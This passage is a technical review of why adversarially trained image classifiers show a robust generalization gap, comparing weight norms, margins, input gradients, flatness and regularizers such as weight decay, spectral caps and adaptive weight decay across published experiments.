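A regression gives a second estimate of what norms add. For networks with an attacked training loss of at most 1.5, Kim and colleagues predicted the gap from this loss and one other measure. With the least useful second measures, the regression explained 86% of the variation in the gap, so the loss alone explains no more than that. It explained 88% when the second measure was the logarithm of the Frobenius product, and 91% when it was the size of the input gradient. A procedure that selected measures one at a time did not choose a weight norm among its first four.

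Like the groups, the regression doesn't account for architecture. The weight norm differs by 100 between architectures, so a linear term for it can't capture a much smaller trend within each one.

The path norm appears to be more strongly correlated with the gap than the Frobenius product, with a τ of 0.63 among the well-fitted networks, but a large path norm may partly reflect a close fit. The norm grows with the size of the scores, so doubling all the output weights quadruples it without changing any decision. Larger scores also reduce the loss on images that the network already classifies correctly. When networks with a similar loss are compared, τ drops to 0.25, which supports this explanation, although that figure also covers poorly fitted networks.

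### Input gradients, margins and smoothness

Among networks with similar training loss under attack, the size of the input gradient correlates more strongly with the gap than any other measure. The correlation is negative, so networks whose loss changes faster around unperturbed training images tend to have smaller gaps. Kim and colleagues consider this measure the most consistent predictor in their study.

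Fit may again explain some of the correlation's direction, which seems odd for a measure of sensitivity. With two classes and a score difference of z favouring the correct one, the cross-entropy loss changes by 1/(1 + eᶻ) per unit change in that difference, a rate of 0.27 at z = 1 and 0.007 at z = 5. A network that is very confident about its training images therefore has tiny loss gradients, even if its scores are just as sensitive to the input. Grouping networks by their loss on attacked images doesn't equalise their confidence on unperturbed ones. When Kim and colleagues computed the gradient on attacked images instead, its τ among networks with similar loss was only −0.12.

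Networks with larger margins tend to have larger gaps, even though the bound gets smaller as the margin grows. The average probability margin on attacked training images has a τ of 0.79 with the gap. The correlation for training loss is similar in size but opposite in sign, because a network that fits the attacked training images closely has both a low loss and a large average margin.

Kim and colleagues also used 1/γ², where γ is the 10th percentile of the margins. Its τ on attacked images is 0.35, but it falls to −0.01 among networks with an attacked training loss of at most 1.5. The bound predicts a larger gap when γ is smaller, but squaring removes the sign of γ. A standard network that fails badly under attack has a margin near −1, so 1/γ² is close to 1, its smallest possible value. The network's gap is close to zero, so it fits the predicted order even though its margin is strongly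 negative.

Two measures of smoothness also correlate negatively with the gap. The τ is −0.45 for the change in predicted probabilities when an attack alters a training image, and −0.23 for the largest change in the scores per unit of perturbation. Networks that are more stable around their training images thus tend to have larger gaps, which agrees with the earlier finding that VGG-19's decisions were stable around training images but not around many test images.

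Boundary thickness is an extension of the margin that measures the distance over which a network's prediction changes from one class to another. Its τ is −0.02 across all the networks but strongly negative among those trained with plain adversarial training, the only kind tested when the measure was proposed. Xiao and colleagues also used only plain adversarial training in their experiments, so their evidence about weight norms might not hold across other training methods.

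### Networks trained by other researchers

Kim and colleagues repeated the analysis on more than 100 networks from RobustBench, a public collection of robust image classifiers. The collection covers CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and includes transformers and networks trained on images from generative models. Norms predicted the gap much less consistently in these networks than in the group's own experiments.

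| Dataset | Measure | All networks | Same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Frobenius product | 0.10 | 0.12 ± 0.40 |
| CIFAR-10 | Path norm | 0.02 | 0.24 ± 0.26 |
| CIFAR-100 | Frobenius product | 0.17 | 0.30 ± 0.30 |
| CIFAR-100 | Path norm | 0.09 | 0.55 ± 0.05 |

Holding the architecture fixed again raises every correlation, but the correlations vary widely between architectures, partly because there are few networks of each. The 63 CIFAR-10 networks then available included 15 WRN28-10s and 14 WRN34-10s. If norms and gaps were unrelated, τ for 15 networks would still have a standard deviation of about 0.19 by chance. A τ of 0.12 is therefore consistent with no relation, and also with the 0.37 from the larger experiment. ImageNet had too few networks to compare within architectures.

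The gaps also vary less among the RobustBench networks. Researchers submit to RobustBench because their networks are robust, so failed and badly overfitted networks are mostly missing. In a sample of 30 of its CIFAR-10 networks, the gaps under PGD ranged from roughly 10 to 25 points, compared with 0 to 70 in the main experiment. The narrower range makes any real relation between weight norms and the gap harder to detect.

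Other differences between the networks could also hide a relation between weight norms and the gap. Kim and colleagues suggest that the choice of activation function and training data may change the norms. A network with a smooth activation such as Swish lacks the exact scaling properties of a ReLU network, so its norms may not be comparable with those of a ReLU network of the same shape. The theorem of Xiao and colleagues doesn't cover the transformers, because it is for layers that alternate weight matrices and activations. Attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, so a product of weight norms doesn't limit a transformer's output in the same way.

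The choice of attack probably matters little. Kim and colleagues measured the gap for the same 30 networks with both AutoAttack and PGD, and the two measurements were almost linearly related for all but two networks. Unlike the norms, average loss, average margin and the input gradient had correlations with the gap of at least 0.25 in absolute value on all three datasets.

### CIFAR-100

Xiao and colleagues found larger norms under adversarial training on CIFAR-100, but this is little evidence about whether norms determine the gap. Their 2023 VGG-19 had a robust gap of almost 79 points on this dataset, so its accuracy on attacked test images was at most about 21%.

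When test accuracy is that low, the gap mostly reflects how many attacked training images the network fits. Larger norms could help a network memorise more of these images and so widen its gap, even if smaller norms would not improve its test accuracy.

CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10 and a tenth as many training images per class. The extra classes also give the last weight matrix ten times as many rows. These differences could make both the norm product and the gap larger on CIFAR-100, even if neither depends on the other.

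### The number of training images

More training data usually narrows the gap, so a norm that explains the gap should change in a way that is consistent with this. The bound already contains a factor of 1/√n. Going from 10,000 to 50,000 images, the smallest and largest training sets that Xiao and colleagues used, divides this factor by 2.24. If the norm of each of 16 layers also grew by just over 5%, the product of the norms would cancel that reduction, and any further growth would make the bound rise while the gap shrank.

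Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) found that, in standard training, leading generalization bounds grew with the size of the training set while the actual generalization error fell. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) cites this result and reports the same pattern for some bounds based on Frobenius norms. In its experiments, the pattern occurred mostly in small networks, for example with two layers and a width of eight, and looking only at averages would have hidden it.

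For the VGG networks, Xiao and colleagues emphasise the comparison between training methods at the same sample size. This comparison can't show whether the bound falls as the sample size grows. Testing that would require multiplying the ratio of norm product to margin by 1/√n at each sample size and comparing the result with the measured gap.

When the adversarially trained networks of Kim and colleagues differ only in the use of extra images, ψ for the Frobenius product is 0.35, and 0.45 among those with an attacked training loss of at most 1.5. Extra images usually narrow the gap, so a positive ψ suggests that they usually lower the norm product too. This is consistent with the explanation, unlike the cases from standard training.

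Differences in how closely the networks fit their training images could explain the result here too. A network trained on more images may fit each one less closely, which would lower its training accuracy and perhaps its norms. The values of τ also vary widely, with a standard deviation of about 0.7.

### Norm measures in standard training

Studies of norm measures in standard training help us judge how far to trust correlations like these. Jiang and colleagues found that the product of spectral norms correlated strongly and negatively with the gap. Dziugaite and colleagues argue against relying on averages at all, because the predictions of a theory that explains generalization should hold in every condition it is meant to cover, and an average can hide conditions in which the theory always fails.

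They trained thousands of networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, changing one setting at a time: learning rate, width, depth, training-set size or dataset. For each change, they trained ten networks with different random seeds at each of the two settings and counted how often a measure wrongly predicted whether the gap would grow or shrink. This error rate corresponds to (1 − τ)/2. They gave less weight to differences in the gap that could be due to the test set's limited size, and discarded comparisons with too little signal.

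Each of the 24 measures predicted the wrong direction with every random seed for at least one change of settings. Path norms did well on average and spectral norms poorly, which agrees with Jiang and colleagues. Norm-based measures were the best available when only the learning rate changed. Most measures failed when depth changed. Changes in width usually affected the gap too little to test, so only 328 of 4,000 such comparisons passed the filter.

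Dziugaite and colleagues trained every network to the same cross-entropy loss and to zero training error, so the generalization gap equalled the test error. Kim and colleagues, who studied adversarial training, couldn't easily do the same because TRADES and MART minimise different losses from plain adversarial training. This difference accounts for much of the uncertainty about how norms relate to the robust gap.

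Dziugaite and colleagues also explain how a norm can predict generalization without affecting it. A support vector machine, for example, finds the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a score of at least 1 for the correct class. If the classes lie close together, the vector has to be long, and the classifier may also make more errors on new data. The vector's length then predicts the error rate because both depend on how close the classes are. But the length can't cause the errors, since halving the vector after training changes no decision.

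The same could be true of adversarially trained networks if images that are hard to separate under attack both require larger norms and lead to more test errors.

*Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues, 2026), a more recent benchmark of three kinds of convolutional network on CIFAR-10, again found only weak correlations for norms in standard training. It uses an average like ψ, on which the product of spectral norms scored −0.06 for the ordinary gap. A measure listed as a path norm scored 0.14, but its formula sums the logarithms of the layers' Frobenius norms, so it is the logarithm of their product.

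Nakai and colleagues also tested the networks on images altered by common corruptions and by sequences of small perturbations, neither of which is chosen to fool the network. The correlation for the Frobenius product disappeared, with scores of −0.02 and −0.06. The input gradient scored 0.18 on corrupted images, the opposite sign from its score for adversarially trained networks. A measure's correlation with one kind of gap may therefore disappear or change sign for another, and results from standard training can't establish what happens under attack.

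The size of the correlation also depended on which setting changed. The Frobenius product's correlation with the ordinary gap was 0.17 when the learning rate changed and 0.49 when weight decay changed, the latter higher than for any other measure in the benchmark. Weight decay acts directly on the weights, and it is one of the settings that Kim and colleagues kept constant in all 1,344 networks.

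## What happens to the gap when weight norms are reduced directly

We can't tell from a correlation whether large weight norms widen the robust generalization gap or merely accompany it. A better test is to train the same network several times on the same attacked images, penalizing large weights more strongly each time. If large norms widen the gap, reducing them should narrow it.

Weight norms have to be reduced during training to affect the gap, because scaling down the weights of a trained ReLU network without biases doesn't change how it classifies any input. A penalty on the weights during training does change the network's classifications, but it also affects how closely the network fits its training images and how fast its weights change. Either side effect could alter the gap.

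Reducing weight norms in adversarial training is useful only if robust test error falls, and a smaller gap does not guarantee that. *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay* compares two residual networks after standard training on CIFAR-100. One had a weight norm of 17.86 and classified 98.57% of the training images and 83.23% of the test images correctly. The other had a norm of 14.39 and reached 95.29% and 83.21%. The second network's gap was smaller, 12.08 points instead of 15.34, because it was less accurate on the training images, and it was no better on the test images.

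### Stronger weight decay

Xiao and colleagues trained VGG-16 and VGG-19 adversarially with and without weight decay. The networks trained with weight decay had smaller products of layer norms and smaller robust generalization gaps. They then raised the weight decay coefficient from 1×10⁻³ to 9×10⁻³, or from 2 to 18 times their usual value.

The norms fell steadily and the training error rose. From 6×10⁻³ upwards the 5th-percentile margin was negative, so the network misclassified more than 5% of the attacked training images. At 9×10⁻³ the network learned nothing, and its robust error was 90% on both the training and test sets. The gap there was therefore zero, although Xiao and colleagues describe it as smallest at intermediate values, around 3×10⁻³ to 7×10⁻³.

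Underfitting alone can narrow the gap. Suppose a stronger penalty raises the training error from 0% to 30% and the test error from 59% to 62%. The gap falls from 59 to 32 points, even though the network does worse on both sets. The failed network is the extreme case. Its training error is 89.98 points higher than that of the VGG-19 trained with the usual weight decay, and its test error is 31.08 points higher, so the gap of 58.90 points disappears.

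Xiao and colleagues tried weight decay values above the usual 5×10⁻⁴, but the usual value gave the best robust accuracy. Weaker decay doesn't seem to help either, since it produced less robust networks in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*.

Robust test error is lowest at a moderate weight decay. The norm explanation is consistent with this, because test error is the sum of training error and the gap, and stronger weight decay raises training error while shrinking the gap. But weight decay could produce the same pattern just by limiting how much of the training set the network memorises, regardless of its weight norms.

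The smallest value in the sweep, probably a norm-to-margin ratio, was about three times the value for standard training. Xiao and colleagues also report that adversarially trained networks kept the larger norms even at a weight decay of 10⁻², where training failed completely. If so, a network can have larger norms than a standard network and no robust generalization gap.

The fall in the norms may also overstate how much the networks changed. Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, found that 13 layers was the deepest VGG network they could train on CIFAR-10 from a standard initialization without batch normalization. This makes it more likely that the VGG-16 and VGG-19 networks in the sweep used batch normalization. The weights of a normalized layer settle at a length proportional to $\lambda^{-1/4}$, so a ninefold increase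 in weight decay divides that length by 1.73 if the gradients stay the same. Over 16 such layers, the product of the raw norms would fall by a factor of about 6,600, even though the lengths have no effect on what the layers compute.

### Penalties compared with early stopping

Rice and colleagues tested two penalties on an 18-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10 with a radius of 8/255. The ℓ2 penalty is ordinary weight decay. The ℓ1 penalty is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights and pushes many weights to zero. The table compares the best setting of each penalty with early stopping using a validation set.

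| Method | Lowest robust test error | Robust test error at the end | Standard test error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 46.7% | 46.9% | 18.2% |
| ℓ1 penalty | 48.6% | 53.0% | 15.9% |
| ℓ2 penalty | 46.4% | 55.2% | 15.7% |

For early stopping, "the end" means the epoch selected using the validation set. An appendix gives the error with the ℓ2 penalty as 51.4% instead of 55.2%, but it also gives a rise of 8.8 points from the lowest error, which is consistent with 55.2%.

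Even at its best setting, neither penalty prevented robust overfitting. At its best epoch, the network with the ℓ2 penalty was only 0.3 points better than the one without it. Much stronger penalties removed the overfitting, but the training and test curves coincided because the networks fitted the training images so poorly, and their final robust test error was worse.

Rice and colleagues mostly tried coefficients a factor of ten apart, so they could have missed a better value in between. *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay* tested 17 values between 5×10⁻⁵ and 5×10⁻³ on a wide residual network. The best, 8.9×10⁻⁴, still led to robust overfitting.

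The case for an ℓ1 penalty comes from linear classifiers, where an ℓ∞ attack lowers the score by an amount that grows with the sum of the absolute weights. For example, two weight vectors for CIFAR-10 images can both have an ℓ2 norm of 1, one with a single nonzero weight and the other with 3,072 equal weights. At a radius of 8/255, an attack lowers the first classifier's score by 0.03 and the second's by 1.74. An ℓ2 penalty is the same for both vectors, while an ℓ1 penalty is 55 times as large for the second.

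Yin and colleagues concluded from their bounds that limiting the ℓ1 norm might improve robust generalization. In their experiments on linear classifiers and neural networks, an ℓ1 penalty reduced the adversarial generalization error. They define this error as the difference between the loss on new data and the training loss, so underfitting could also have reduced it.

The results of Rice and colleagues are discouraging for deep networks, since even the best epoch with the ℓ1 penalty was 1.9 points worse than the best without it. However, they penalised the weights of every layer. Yin and colleagues' theory, which covers networks with one hidden layer, supports an ℓ1 limit on the first layer, where the attack enters. Penalising only that layer might harm the fit less.

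### Capping the spectral norms

Farnia and colleagues set a hard limit on each layer instead of a penalty. If a layer's spectral norm σ(W) exceeds a chosen cap β, their method scales the whole matrix down to the cap:

$$W_{\text{SN}}=\frac{W}{\max(1,\;\sigma(W)/\beta)}.$$

With β = 1.6, a matrix with spectral norm 4 shrinks to 40% of its size, and one with spectral norm 1.2 stays the same. Since no layer can stretch a difference between two inputs by more than β, a network with l layers can stretch it by at most $\beta^l$. The cap also limits how large the scores can get, so a low training loss requires weights that give a large margin for their size.

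The experiments covered MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, with networks ranging from one hidden layer to a ResNet. The networks had no weight decay, dropout or batch normalization, so their norms don't have the scaling problem in the other experiments. For each combination of network and attack, Farnia and colleagues used a validation set of 500 images to choose β from four to six values. Their Euclidean attacks could move a CIFAR-10 image by up to 2.44, about 5% of an average image's length.

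The table shows selected results on CIFAR-10, before and after the cap. All accuracies are for attacked images.

| Network | Attack | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | PGD, Euclidean | 99% → 100% | 49% → 55% | 50 → 45 |
| Inception | PGD, Euclidean | 99% → 100% | 53% → 58% | 46 → 42 |
| One hidden layer | PGD, Euclidean | 57% → 55% | 36% → 46% | 21 → 9 |
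| ResNet | PGD, ℓ∞ | 98% → 72% | 44% → 53% | 54 → 19 |
| Inception | PGD, ℓ∞ | 98% → 62% | 48% → 56% | 50 → 6 |
| AlexNet | One step, ℓ∞ | 100% → 67% | 51% → 56% | 49 → 11 |

The cap raised test accuracy in every row as well as narrowing the gap. Under the ℓ∞ attacks, though, most of the narrowing came from a poorer fit to the training data. The Inception network's gap fell by 44 points, 36 from lower training accuracy and only 8 from higher test accuracy.

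The first three rows are better evidence about norms because training accuracy hardly changed. Test accuracy rose by 6, 5 and 10 points, so lowering the norms can improve robustness even when the training fit stays the same. But in the two deep networks, a gap of more than 40 points remained.

In an experiment by Farnia and colleagues, capping convolutions incorrectly narrowed the gap, but by less than capping them correctly. The usual older method computes the spectral norm of the small set of weights that a convolution reuses, not of the whole operation, which can stretch its input much more. When they used this method on AlexNet with a cap of 1.6, the true spectral norms of the two convolutional layers were 7.72 and 7.45. Under PGD, the network's accuracy was 100% on the training set and 55% on the validation set. With the correct method, both norms were 1.6 and the accuracies were 92%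 and 60%. Without a cap, the accuracies were 100% and 48%.

Farnia and colleagues also compared the cap with other methods on the same network. Dropout, one of these, randomly switches off units during training.

| Method | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 48% | 52 |
| Spectral cap | 92% | 60% | 32 |
| Weight decay, 5×10⁻⁴ | 84% | 55% | 29 |
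| Batch normalization | 100% | 54% | 46 |
| Dropout | 99% | 52% | 47 |

The network trained with the spectral cap was the most robust, even though weight decay produced the smallest gap. Batch normalization raised validation accuracy by 6 points without limiting any norm or worsening the fit, so a gain of 5 or 6 points at a fixed training fit is not specific to methods that reduce norms.

These early results come from 2018 experiments that used older architectures and at most 15 attack steps. The evaluation did not include AutoAttack, which appeared later.

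### Adaptive weight decay

Fixed weight decay applies the same coefficient λ throughout training, although the pull of the cross-entropy loss on the weights keeps changing. *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay* recalculates the coefficient at every update t:

$$\lambda_t=c\,\frac{\|\nabla_w L\|}{\|w\|}.$$

Here w contains all the network's weights, $\nabla_w L$ is the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, and c is a constant. Each update shrinks the weights by a fixed fraction c of the length of the gradient step, or 2.2% if c = 0.022. With this value of c, a gradient norm of 0.5 and a weight norm of 10 give a coefficient of 0.0011. If the weight norm falls to 5 and the gradient stays the same, the coefficient doubles. The method smooths the coefficient by averaging it with earlier values.

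The experiments used seven-step PGD at a radius of 8/255 and compared the best adaptive weight decay setting with the best fixed one. For a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, switching from fixed to adaptive decay lowered the weight norm from 35.58 to 7.11. It also raised accuracy from 45.19% to 50.03% under AutoAttack and from 84.31% to 87.08% on unperturbed images. Strong fixed decay had prevented robust overfitting but resulted in a poor fit, while adaptive decay prevented it and gave the best robust validation accuracy.

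Early stopping does not explain these gains, because the researchers chose every network, whether trained with fixed or adaptive weight decay, at its best epoch on a validation set. Shorter training does narrow the difference. When training was cut from 200 epochs to 50, the CIFAR-10 result with fixed weight decay rose from 45.7% to 48.0%, while the result with adaptive weight decay fell from 50.0% to 49.5%.

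Adaptive weight decay helps little when there is little overfitting to prevent. On CIFAR-10, it raised AutoAttack accuracy by 0.5 points at a radius of 2/255, 2.3 points at 4/255 and 4.9 points at 8/255. On ImageNet, where the networks underfit, the best robust accuracy was 26.84% with adaptive decay and 26.71% with fixed decay.

To check whether these gains came with a poorer fit, we can compare the networks' losses on attacked training images. The paper reports this loss plus the fixed penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² for each network, so we subtract the penalty. For an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with adaptive decay, this gives 0.80 − 0.000445 × 7.89², or about 0.77. The table shows each quantity with fixed and then adaptive weight decay.

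| Dataset | Network | Weight norm | Attacked training loss | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 28.4 → 7.9 | 0.75 → 0.77 | 43.2% → 46.9% |
| FashionMNIST | ResNet18 | 14.4 → 9.1 | 0.42 → 0.40 | 78.7% → 79.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | WRN28-10 | 25.6 → 15.0 | 2.87 → 2.56 | 16.7% → 19.7% |
| SVHN | ResNet18 | 102.1 → 5.4 | 1.02 → 1.15 | 44.2% → 47.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet18 | 22.7 → 12.9 | 1.89 → 2.14 | 21.9% → 25.0% |
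| CIFAR-100 | WRN28-10 | 51.3 → 13.4 | 0.01 → 1.47 | 22.5% → 27.2% |

FashionMNIST contains small pictures of clothing, and Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. In the first three rows, the training loss hardly changed or fell. The ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 gained 3.7 points of robust accuracy with a weight norm less than a third as large and almost the same training loss. In the last row, the networks are hard to compare because the one with fixed weight decay had memorised the attacked training images and the one with adaptive decay had not.

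This is the closest these experiments come to lowering the norm while holding the fit under a strong attack fixed. However, networks with the same average loss can have different training errors, and the norms are computed from the raw weights rather than the fused weights that the bound requires.

### The effective learning rate

With batch normalization, the norm of a layer's weights affects the network only by changing how fast the layer learns. Suppose we multiply the weights of a normalized layer by k and its learning rate by k², and train without weight decay. The layer computes the same function as before, but its gradient is k times smaller, so each step is k² / k = k times as long. Because the weights and the steps are scaled by the same factor, the weights pass through the same sequence of directions as in the original run, and the two networks make identical decisions at every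 update.

Weight decay on a layer followed by normalization acts through the effective learning rate η/‖w‖², not through the size of the weights. This makes the results for residual networks harder to interpret, both those of Rice and colleagues and those with adaptive weight decay. The last layer has no normalization after it, so a penalty can reduce its norm and so affect the bound. But nobody has reported how much of the change in robustness comes from that layer.

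Adaptive weight decay changes the effective learning rate in a particular way. Let G again be the size of a normalized layer's gradient when its weights have length 1, so that its actual gradient has size G/‖w‖. If we apply the adaptive rule to this layer alone, each update shortens the squared length of the weights by about 2ηcG and lengthens it by η²G²/‖w‖². The two balance when

$$\|w\|^2=\frac{\eta\,G}{2c},\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \frac{\eta}{\|w\|^2}=\frac{2c}{G}.$$

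The learning rate η has dropped out of the second formula. If G stays the same, dividing the learning rate by 10 has these effects once the layer reaches its new balance:

| Weight decay | Balanced weight norm | Effective learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Falls by 44% | Falls by 68% |
| Adaptive | Falls by 68% | Stays the same |

Adaptive weight decay thus partly cancels the learning-rate schedule. As the learning rate falls, the weights shrink too, so by this calculation the direction of a layer's weights keeps changing at nearly the same rate until the last few epochs. Rice and colleagues suggested that robust overfitting begins once the learning rate is low enough. Adaptive weight decay may therefore prevent it by keeping the effective learning rate high, with small norms as a by-product.

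Some results from standard training agree with this. On CIFAR-100, raising the learning rate from 0.1 to 1 lowered accuracy from 80.5% to 7.9% with fixed weight decay, but only from 80.7% to 77.6% with adaptive decay. The calculation is only approximate for real networks, because the method uses one coefficient for all layers and G changes as the fit improves.

The LARS optimizer adjusts each layer's learning rate to make its step roughly proportional to its weight norm, so that larger weights no longer change direction more slowly. When *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay* combined LARS with adaptive decay on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy still rose from 43.28% to 46.82%, about as much as without LARS. This suggests that the effective learning rate is not the whole explanation. But LARS alone changed neither the norms nor the accuracy much, so it may have had little influence on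 the steps in these runs.

Removing batch normalization would make the norms easier to interpret, but it also changes robustness. Galloway and colleagues found that after standard training, an eight-layer VGG network classified 52.9% of PGD-attacked CIFAR-10 test images correctly without batch normalization and 35.7% with it. Batch normalization instead improved robustness in the AlexNet that Farnia and colleagues trained adversarially. Researchers would therefore have to compare norms only among networks that all use batch normalization or all lack it.

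Spectral caps have a similar side effect. While a layer is at its cap, the method rescales the underlying matrix W before using it, so only the direction of W matters. Gradient steps then increase the norm of W, which makes its direction change more slowly, as with batch normalization. Unlike weight decay on a normalized layer, the cap does limit the matrix that the network uses. To isolate the effect of that limit, one could train with several caps, rescale W after each update so that every run has the same effective learning rate, and compare robust test error at equal attacked training loss.

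## Other explanations of the gap: flatness, curvature and stability

Weight decay and spectral caps change more than a network's norms, so another property may be responsible when they narrow the gap. The main candidates are flatness (how little the loss rises when the weights change slightly), curvature (how much the loss rises when an image changes) and stability (how little the trained weights depend on any single training image). Flatness is the most direct alternative to the norm explanation, because the usual measure of it doesn't depend on the overall size of the weights. Bounds based on curvature or stability contain weight norms, so norms could be one factor among several in those explanations.

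### Flatness

A trained network's weights lie in a flat region of the loss if the robust loss barely rises when we shift them slightly and attack the images again. If it rises a lot, they lie in a sharp region. Flatness might narrow the gap because the training and test losses have similar but slightly displaced minima. Weights at the minimum of the training loss are then slightly off the minimum of the test loss, which raises the test loss much more in a sharp region than in a flat one.

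Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, measured the average rise in robust loss under a random shift ν of the weights θ:

$$\mathbb E_\nu\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta+\nu,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]-\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y),\qquad \|\nu_j\|\le\xi\,\|W_j\|_F\ \text{ in every layer } j.$$

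They averaged this over test images with ξ = 0.5, so each layer could move by up to half its own norm. A lower average means a flatter region. They also computed a worst-case version, which uses the most harmful shift and a much smaller ξ of 0.00075.

The limit on ν has to be proportional to the weights, because absolute measures of curvature depend on scale. Stutz and colleagues scaled an adversarially trained ResNet-18 up and down by a factor of two without affecting its robustness. The largest eigenvalue of its Hessian was 1,990 originally, 505 after scaling up and 7,936 after scaling down. Doubling the weights stretches the loss to twice its width, which divides the curvature by about four. The relative measure stays the same, but it can still change when we rescale a single hidden unit, because the limit applies to whole layers.

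Stutz and colleagues found that flatness worsened during robust overfitting. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs and first lowered the learning rate at epoch 60. From then on, their average-case and worst-case flatness measures, which are higher for less flat networks, rose together with the robust test loss, so early stopping selects a flatter network. Across networks trained with many different methods, the linear correlation with robust test loss was 0.85 for the average-case measure and 0.54 for the worst-case measure.

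These correlations are with test loss, not the gap. Stutz and colleagues also list robust errors for 19 networks, which allow a direct comparison. The table shows six of these networks.

| Training method | Robust training error | Robust test error | Gap (points) | Average-case flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 10.7% | 62.8% | 52.1 | 1.21 |
| Label smoothing | 8.0% | 61.2% | 53.2 | 0.65 |
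| TRADES | 15.8% | 56.7% | 40.9 | 0.57 |
| Weight decay | 32.8% | 58.1% | 25.3 | 0.50 |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 43.1% | 54.3% | 11.2 | 0.35 |
| Extra unlabelled images | 43.2% | 48.9% | 5.7 | 0.32 |

Across all 19 networks, Kendall's τ between average-case flatness and the gap is 0.67, so the sharper of two networks usually has the larger gap. But robust training error correlates even more strongly with the gap, with a τ of −0.91. Among the seven networks that misclassify less than 12% of attacked training images, the τ for flatness drops to 0.14. Seven networks are too few to rule out a relation, but much of the overall correlation seems to come from how closely the networks fit their training images, as it does for norms.

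Flatness predicts robust test error better than norms do, with a τ of 0.49 over the 19 networks. Flatter networks tend to withstand attacks on new images better, while Kim and colleagues found that networks with larger norms had slightly higher robust test accuracy.

Label smoothing, which replaces each label with a slightly less certain one, is an exception to the pattern because it nearly halved the flatness measure but left the gap about the same. The measure uses the loss, and a less confident network's loss changes less even if an attack changes just as many of its decisions. Flatness also correlated only weakly with the gap in Kim and colleagues' larger experiment.

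### Training for flatness

Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, tried to improve flatness directly. Their method adds a second attack, on the weights:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|\nu_j\|\le\xi\|W_j\|_F}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\,\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}L(\theta+\nu,\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i).$$

Each update adversarially perturbs the images first and then the weights. It computes the gradient at the perturbed weights and applies it to the original weights. The weight perturbation is typically limited to 1% of the norm of each layer's weights.

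Wu and colleagues justify the method with a PAC-Bayesian bound that adds random noise to the weights. Such a bound contains the term ‖w‖²/(2σ²), where w is the vector of all the weights and σ is the size of the noise in each weight. If the noise is proportional to the weights, so that σ = α‖w‖, this term becomes 1/(2α²) and the norm cancels. This leaves a constant plus the rise in robust error that the noise causes.

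The constant is large. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so noise half as long as the whole weight vector corresponds to an α of about 0.00015. With 50,000 training images, the constant part of the bound is then about 84, although an error rate can't exceed 1. By this argument, flatness could replace norms in a bound, but the bound is too large to guarantee a small gap.

In Stutz and colleagues' networks, adversarial weight perturbation narrowed the gap by 40.9 points. Robust training error rose by 32.4 points and robust test error fell by 8.5, so most of the narrowing came from a poorer fit to the training data. With early stopping, test error was 54.6% for plain adversarial training and 53.6% for weight perturbation.

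The benefit was larger with TRADES. *S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding weight perturbation to TRADES raised AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.6% to 51.7% for a ResNet-18 and from 52.7% to 56.2% for a wide residual network.

We can't tell from these gains whether flatness or smaller norms are responsible. When Kim and colleagues switched between ordinary SGD and adversarial weight perturbation, the gap and the product of layer norms changed in the same direction in about 78% of pairs. Adversarial weight perturbation may therefore reduce norms as well as sharpness.

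### The Weight-Curvature Index

Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index*, combine norms and curvature in one number:

$$\mathrm{WCI}=\sum_k\sqrt{\|W_k\|_F^2\;\mathrm{Tr}(H_k)}.$$

$H_k$ is the Hessian of the robust training loss with respect to the weights of layer $k$. Its trace, $\mathrm{Tr}(H_k)$, is the sum of the curvatures along each weight.

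The formula comes from a trade-off in a PAC-Bayesian bound. Adding noise of variance $\sigma_k^2$ to layer k contributes two terms to the bound:

$$\frac{\|W_k\|_F^2}{2\beta\sigma_k^2}+\mathrm{Tr}(H_k)\,\sigma_k^2,$$

where β is a positive constant. More noise reduces the first term but raises the second, because the loss rises faster where it curves more. The best choice of $\sigma_k^2$ makes the two terms equal, and their sum is then $\sqrt{2/\beta}$ times the layer's contribution to the index. *Improving Robust Generalization by Direct PAC-Bayesian Bound Minimization* (2022) had already used the trace of the Hessian in a PAC-Bayesian method against overfitting in adversarial training.

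The index can include the norm explanation as a special case, because larger norms raise the index when curvature stays fixed. But if a layer feeds into batch normalization, doubling its weights divides its curvature by four and leaves the index unchanged. For example, if the layer's norm doubles from 10 to 20, its trace falls from 400 to 100, and it still contributes 200 to the index. The index also adds the layers' contributions instead of multiplying them. At fixed curvature, making every norm 10% larger raises the index by 10%, while the product of norms in a 19-layer network grows sixfold.

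Xu and Zhang's derivation leaves out one part of the gap, the difference on new data between the trained network's loss and the average loss of its noisy versions. They assume this difference rises and falls with the curvature term.

They tested the index on an 18-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. The index rose with robust test loss and the generalization gap during robust overfitting, including in runs with stronger weight penalties or altered training images. This is promising, but the evidence is a set of training curves rather than a rank correlation across many networks. In an appendix, they define the generalization gap as the difference between standard and robust error, which is not the robust generalization gap.

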